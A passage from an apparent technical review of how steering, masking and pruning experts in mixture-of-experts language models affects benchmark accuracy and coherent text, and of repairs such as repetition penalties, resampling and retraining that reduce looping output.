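Both interventions also lowered accuracy on harmless questions. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.9% to 59.0% with steering and to 45.4% with masking. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it fell from 68.9% to 63.0% with steering and to 50.1% with masking. Masking left DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 30.8% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether the models' writing was coherent.

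Fayyaz and colleagues saw almost no change on their control test, but that test gives the model a passage to read, while MMLU relies on knowledge stored in the model. They also ran the control test with experts chosen to make the model follow a document. Steering could therefore lower MMLU scores without affecting the control test results.

Garbled replies to harmless requests were probably much rarer than one in five, based on the fluency ratings. If a fifth of a model's replies got the lowest rating and the rest got the highest, its mean score would fall from 1 to about 0.8, which is too large a loss to call minimal. Loops of grammatical sentences could have been more common, since the judge may not have marked them down.

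The type of request may explain part of the gap. An expert that is used mainly for one kind of request processes few tokens in others, so demoting it should do less harm there. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the same steered model on both kinds of request with the same text check.

Zhang and colleagues found that routing follows the topic of a request much more than whether the model refuses it. On harmless coding and translation tasks, adding a prefix that induced refusal left at least seven of the eight most-used experts in place, while switching from one task to the other left only about three. This implies that overriding the router can send tokens to experts unsuited to their subject, but the study didn't test whether this caused the garbled replies.

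One experiment suggests that forcing a model to use particular experts isn't enough by itself to make its text incoherent. Athmaram and colleagues forced one expert associated with religion in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B while the model continued neutral openings such as "Let me tell you about". Religious words became about seven times as likely as when they forced random experts, but the generated text changed little. They measured that change by counting religious words and didn't rate coherence, so some replies may still have been less coherent.

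In Athmaram and colleagues' experiment with colons in Python code, steering did change the text. It produced strings like "188108824081" in place of a type name, which are useless as code. The effect also continued after the steering stopped. When they steered only the first four tokens, digits still made up 60% of the output, compared with 79% when they steered every token. The digits already written evidently made more digits likely. These outputs were only 12 tokens long, too short to show the long loops that other researchers have found.

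### How many experts, and in which layers

Light interventions can leave written answers intact or even improve them. For example, Bandarkar and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's mathematics scores by forcing only one or two experts in a layer.

*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava, 2026) provides the clearest benign evidence on heavier masking. The researchers masked the experts with the smallest weights while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B translated programs from one language to another. A reply counted as preserved if it matched the unmasked model's reply exactly or was valid code at least 85% similar to it. The table gives results for 100 prompts, with layers numbered from 0 to 39.

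| Masked in each affected layer | Share of all experts | Replies preserved | Replies with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, layers 0–9 | 10% | 64 | 92 |
| 40%, layers 10–29 | 20% | 67 | 96 |
| 40%, layers 30–39 | 10% | 80 | 95 |
| 30%, all layers | 30% | 63 | 85 |
| 40%, all layers | 40% | 55 | 83 |

Even with 40% of the experts masked in every layer, 83 of 100 replies were still valid code, so most of the damage was not incoherent text. On a larger set of 300 prompts, masking 30% in every layer preserved half of the replies. Sharma and colleagues read a sample of the rest and found that many were valid programs for a slightly different task or had stray reasoning in the middle of the code. Some were acceptable rewrites that the scoring had penalized for differing from the original. Running six experts per token instead of eight, a milder change with no masking, preserved all 100 replies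 in a separate test, so the scoring doesn't penalize every small disturbance.

Sharma and colleagues lowered the length limit from 5,000 tokens to 1,200 because heavily masked models drifted further from the task and leaked more reasoning at the higher limit. The lower limit makes runaway replies harder to detect, and the same masked model might look worse in a test that allowed longer answers.

The location of the masked experts mattered as much as their number. Masking 10% of all experts, all of them in the first ten layers, did about as much harm as masking 30% spread over the whole model. Masking did the least harm in the last five layers. With half of the experts in those layers masked, the model preserved 419 of 500 replies on new prompts.

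Masking experts in the last layers is not always safe. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of masking experts that a model uses only for a particular language. Accuracy on mathematics problems in that language clearly fell when the masked experts were in early or late layers, but hardly changed when they were in middle layers. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found the middle layers fragile and the late ones tolerant. The results probably differed because the two studies masked very different experts.

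How the experts were chosen may also explain why Qwen3.6 did so much better in Jha's study, where removing half its experts didn't lower its score on one set of short Python problems. Jha ranked experts by their contribution on data that was mostly code, while Sharma and colleagues ranked them by the size of their weights, regardless of the task. The studies also used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

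### The same experts, switched off in different ways

Two programs can disable the same experts and produce completely different text. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares refilling the disabled experts' slots under the model's usual weight rule, skipping the disabled experts, and skipping them with renormalisation. A fourth method refills the slots but weights the experts by their probabilities from before the masking, without renormalising.

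They disabled the half of the experts in each layer that scored lowest on a measure of activation. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text for four of the models they tested. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained without renormalisation, while Granite-3.1-3B, a small IBM model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B were trained with it.

| Model | Intact | Refill, usual rule | Skip | Skip and renormalise | Refill, original probabilities |
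|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 233 | 799 | 16,073 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 45 | 17 | 258,622 | 17 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 44 | 113 | 74 | 10,302 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 112 |

In every row, the worst result comes from the program that handles renormalisation differently from the way the model was trained. Renormalising inflates the experts' combined output in a model trained without it, while omitting it shrinks the output in a model trained with it. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the two columns for skipping experts, with and without renormalisation, use the same surviving experts for a given input to the layer and differ only in how the program scales their weights.

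OLMoE can break this way even with all its experts available. When Cheng and colleagues ran it with four experts per token instead of eight, perplexity was 15 with the usual router weighting and 27,852 with renormalised weights.

The models' written answers still broke down when the method followed the training rule. OLMoE solved 36.2% of school mathematics problems before the experts were disabled and, by a strict check of the final answer, none afterwards under any of the three methods. Under refill it echoed the prompt, under skipping it looped on tokens, and under skipping with renormalisation it stopped early. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 66.2% to at most 1.8%, even by a more lenient check, although its perplexity was only 17 under two of the methods.

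It is unclear how much the weight rule matters in practice. Ali and colleagues saw a far smaller penalty, at most 8.5 points on multiple-choice tests, when they renormalised OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite after pruning. They let other experts fill the empty slots, which leaves less missing weight to make up, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test filling the slots and renormalising together in these two models.

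This matters for the disputed reports because the formula that Fayyaz and colleagues published renormalises the weights in every model, including OLMoE. Anyone who reimplemented the method from that formula could break OLMoE's training rule without noticing. Steering probably didn't cause this kind of collapse in Zhang and colleagues' tests, since their steered OLMoE still scored 44.6% on MMLU, while Cheng and colleagues' renormalised versions scored about 25%. This is less certain for Zhang and colleagues' masked OLMoE, which scored 33.7%.

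The re-tests don't agree either. Zhang and colleagues applied the same steering method to the same release of Qwen3 as Xu, Belguith and colleagues did, but the two teams got very different results, even before any check on the text. They used different prompts and classifiers, and may also have steered the model differently. A failure rate measured with one team's version of a method may therefore not hold for another's.

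## Can coherent text be kept or restored, and what does that show about the cause?

Researchers can restore much of what expert pruning breaks, and the repairs that work are evidence about the cause. Some repairs change what the damaged layers compute. Others leave those layers alone and change only decoding, the step that picks each token from the model's probabilities. If a decoding repair leads to a correct answer, the pruned model must still have been able to produce it.

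Jha tried both kinds of repair on Ornith-1.5-122B, the reasoning model that began to loop when it lost three quarters of its experts. The table shows how many programming problems the pruned model solved. Jha used the development problems to choose and tune the repairs, so the results on new problems are better evidence.

| Repair | What it changes | Problems | Solved without it | Solved with it |
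|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence penalty | Decoding | 120 development | 71 | 86 |
| Edit to four attention heads | Attention | 120 development | 71 | 81 |
| The same edit | Attention | 124 new | 74 | 68 |
| Stopping loops and drawing again | Decoding | 130 new | 89 | 104 |
| Trained corrections and two restored experts per layer | MoE layers | 130 new | 104 | 116 |

The model had the presence penalty in both of the last two rows, and in the last row it could also draw again.

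### Penalties on repetition

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has appeared in the recent text. Jha set the amount to 1.5 and applied it over the last 20,480 tokens, because the software's default window of 64 tokens is too short for many loops. With the penalty, loops that ran to the length limit fell from 44 to 25 out of 120. On the 124 new problems, the number solved rose from 74 to 80, but this difference could be due to chance.

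Chen and Wang's work suggests why some loops survived. A presence penalty is the same size after two repetitions as after 200, while a model's preference for the loop usually keeps growing. Jha used top-p sampling at 0.95, so without a penalty a position locks once the looping token's probability reaches 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A penalty of 1.5 divides the odds by at most 4.5, so the position still locks by the time the odds before the penalty reach about 85 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, a presence penalty of 1.0 left at least 77% of repeated passages locked. A penalty that grew with every occurrence of a token, counted over the whole text, left none locked by the end.

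Ending the loops doesn't guarantee an answer. In Chen and Wang's test of structured replies from Qwen3-4B, combining two growing penalties cut the number of loops that reached the length limit from 59 to zero. But the share of replies in which the model finished its reasoning within 3,000 tokens rose only from 62.2% to 65.6%.

Strong repetition penalties also damage text that repeats itself for good reason. DRY, a widely used penalty, lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 points because derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. Preventing repetition can harm code too. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set half the weights of a dense 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to zero. Blocking repeated sequences then cut the model's coding score from 62.4% to 46.6%.

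### Drawing again

Jha's program stops a reply when it starts to repeat and has the model try again with different random choices, up to three attempts in total. Retrying solved 15 more of the 130 new problems. The successful replies came from the same damaged weights and the same prompts as the failed ones, so in these cases the random choices made during sampling determined whether the model looped.

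Some problems must set off loops much more reliably than others, though. The program made 45 extra draws, and nine problems still ended in a loop after three draws. Those nine used at least 18 of the extra draws, so at most 36 problems can have needed a second draw. If every problem had the same risk of a failed draw, at most about three would have failed three times in a row, rather than nine.

Drawing again also doesn't fix wrong answers, because the program can't detect that a finished answer is wrong. Of the 26 problems that remained unsolved, 16 had a finished wrong answer.

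### Edits to attention and steering

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, designed the edit to four attention heads to stop the loops at their source. It found the directions that these heads wrote most strongly into the residual stream on looping tokens and removed them. The gain seen during development disappeared on new problems, where 47 replies reached the length limit with the edit and 45 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in solved problems runs from −12.9 to +3.2 percentage points, so the edit may have done harm or helped slightly.

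The early gain probably came from fitting the edit to the development problems, sampling luck, or both. Attention may still play a role in loops, since the edit may have targeted the wrong heads or directions. But the failure doesn't support the idea that a few heads cause most loops.

Nguyen and colleagues had more success with steering, in dense models. They first showed that a pruned model can fail to stop even after it has found the answer. A seven-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights set to zero had reached the correct answer in 41% of its unfinished replies to a set of mathematics problems, typically within the first 13% of the text. When they gave this pruned model the original model's reasoning, it assigned a probability of at least 92% to stopping where the original had stopped. The pruned model could still predict a stop at the end of a finished argument, but it often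 failed to reach that point in its own text.

They then computed the average difference between the internal vectors of continuations that ended and those that looped, and steered the model by adding this difference to the residual stream during generation. Accuracy averaged over three tests rose by 1.3 to 3.7 points. In the 14-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, it rose from 44.0% to 47.1%, while the unpruned model scored 71.9%. Training small corrections to the remaining weights helped more, at least on code, where it raised the score from 37.6% to 51.8%, while steering raised it to 42.9%.

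Failure to stop therefore explains only part of the loss, and a smaller part as pruning increases. With 70% of the weights removed, the probability of stopping at the right point fell to about 4% in the smaller model. These experiments removed individual weights rather than experts, and Jha didn't try steering on Ornith, so it is uncertain how well it would work there.

### Training a pruned model not to loop

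Lee and colleagues designed two training objectives to test their account of how a model enters a loop and stays in it. Both are used after pruning, when developers usually retrain the pruned model to match the original's next-token probabilities (distillation).

FOCUS gives more weight during distillation to tokens about which the original model was confident. The aim is to make the pruned model less likely to enter a loop by generating a token to which the original gave a very low probability.

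RePAIR uses pairs of continuations. Lee and colleagues find where one of the pruned model's texts began to loop, then have the unpruned model continue from just before that point. Let ℓ⁺ be the pruned model's average negative log-probability per token on the good continuation, and ℓ⁻ the same for the looping one. Training minimizes

max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

where m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the good continuation is more probable than the loop by that margin.

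The table gives the share of repetitive texts, with perplexity in brackets, for two dense Llama models that had lost a quarter of their width.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% (21.7) | 1.13% (13.9) |
| Ordinary distillation with RePAIR | 2.2% (22.1) | 0.50% (14.0) |
| FOCUS | 1.7% (22.3) | 0.13% (15.4) |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% (23.1) | 0.00% (15.5) |

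Retraining with either objective almost eliminates the loops without restoring the pruned parameters. A smaller network therefore doesn't have to loop, and how developers retrain it matters a great deal. RePAIR had nearly its full effect with about 4,000 pairs.

The results are weaker evidence about whether entry or persistence matters more. Lee and colleagues designed FOCUS mainly to prevent entry, but it also made the model slower to become certain of a sentence they had artificially repeated. The texts were only 100 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would prevent loops in long reasoning.

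Fewer loops didn't make the typical text better. A judge model preferred FOCUS in 40.1% of comparisons and ordinary distillation in another 40.1%. This is unsurprising, since more than 90% of the texts didn't loop under either method.

### Repairing the expert layers

Jha's last repair adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix of the remaining experts in the layers that pruning damaged. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it takes little memory. Jha ran the training documents through the pruned model and fitted the corrections one layer at a time, training each layer to match what all its original experts would have produced from the same input. Jha also restored the two highest-ranked deleted experts in each layer, which raised the number of experts per layer from 64 to 66.

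Jha fixed the models, settings, problems and decision rule before running the final test. Both versions could use the penalty and sample again. The repaired version solved 116 of 130 problems and the other version solved 104, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 15.4).

The repair improved the model's answers even though it removed a median of only 22.8% of the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the pruned and original experts' outputs. A model can evidently write better answers without recovering most of what the missing experts computed. This fits Song and Zheng's finding that the size of a layer's error predicts the damage poorly.

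The repair cut finished wrong answers from 16 to 8 and loops from 9 to 4, so both fell by about half. But in a development test with a single draw, the repaired model solved 93 of 120 problems, compared with 84 for the model with the penalty alone, while almost as many replies reached the length limit (25 against 26). Most of that gain must have come from replies that would have ended anyway. Pruning seems to make the model both worse at solving problems and more prone to loop, and a repair can improve one much more than the other.

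It is unclear whether the corrections or the restored experts contributed more to the repair. With the corrections alone, the model solved 88 of the 120 development problems, which is not clearly better than 84, and Jha didn't test the restored experts without training. The repaired model also took 1.7 times as long to run the final test and showed no gain on two sets of short Python problems.

Jha adapted the corrections from OptEP, the method in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026). OptEP first selects the group of experts that together best reproduce the layer's output, then refits all the weights of those experts. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the paper's most heavily pruned models, with REAP for comparison.

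| Model and task | Experts kept per layer | REAP | OptEP selection | Selection and refitting | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, code | 48 of 128 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, code | 48 of 128 | 41.2 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 66.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 32 of 128 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 97.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, mathematics | 4 of 8 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 47.6 |

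In the two Qwen models, most of the gain over REAP came from choosing better experts. In Mixtral, the choice of experts made little difference, and an earlier method that checks all 70 ways of keeping four experts out of eight reached only 12.0%. Refitting more than doubled the score, perhaps because each of Mixtral's few large experts computes something that no selection of the others can replace. Refitting helped in 19 of 22 settings overall. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues chose and refitted the experts separately for mathematics and for code, and they report accuracy but not how often the text looped.

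In *COMPEL*, Yoon and Choi (2026) adjust the remaining experts using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on each weight. They report almost no loss on Qwen1.5-MoE with a quarter of its experts removed, and performance within 4% of the original with half removed. COMPEL also removes different numbers of experts from different layers, so these results don't isolate the effect of the adjustment. Ali and colleagues rebuilt the adjustment, among other techniques, and found it no better than ordinary refill.

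A repair also has to suit the individual token. *GEAR²* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) fills a missing expert's slot with a rescaled copy of the output of another expert that is already running. In Moonlight with half its experts removed, always copying the best available match gave multiple-choice accuracy 5.0 points lower than filling the slot with a constant. Copying helped only when it was limited to reliable matches and the constant was used otherwise, and the gain was 0.3 points. This is further evidence that the experts in a layer are often poor substitutes for one another.

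Chen and colleagues then added a small trained correction that grows with the routing weight a token has lost. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts from 71.4% to 72.2%. When they applied the correction at the same strength to every token, accuracy fell to 68.6%, below the 70.3% reached with constants alone. The damage evidently varies from token to token, and correcting every token equally adds errors. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired models write coherent text.

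*Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the router, whose scores no longer suit the remaining experts, and proposes retraining only the router. Jha and, separately, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues improved their pruned models without retraining the router, so a mismatched router can't be the whole cause.
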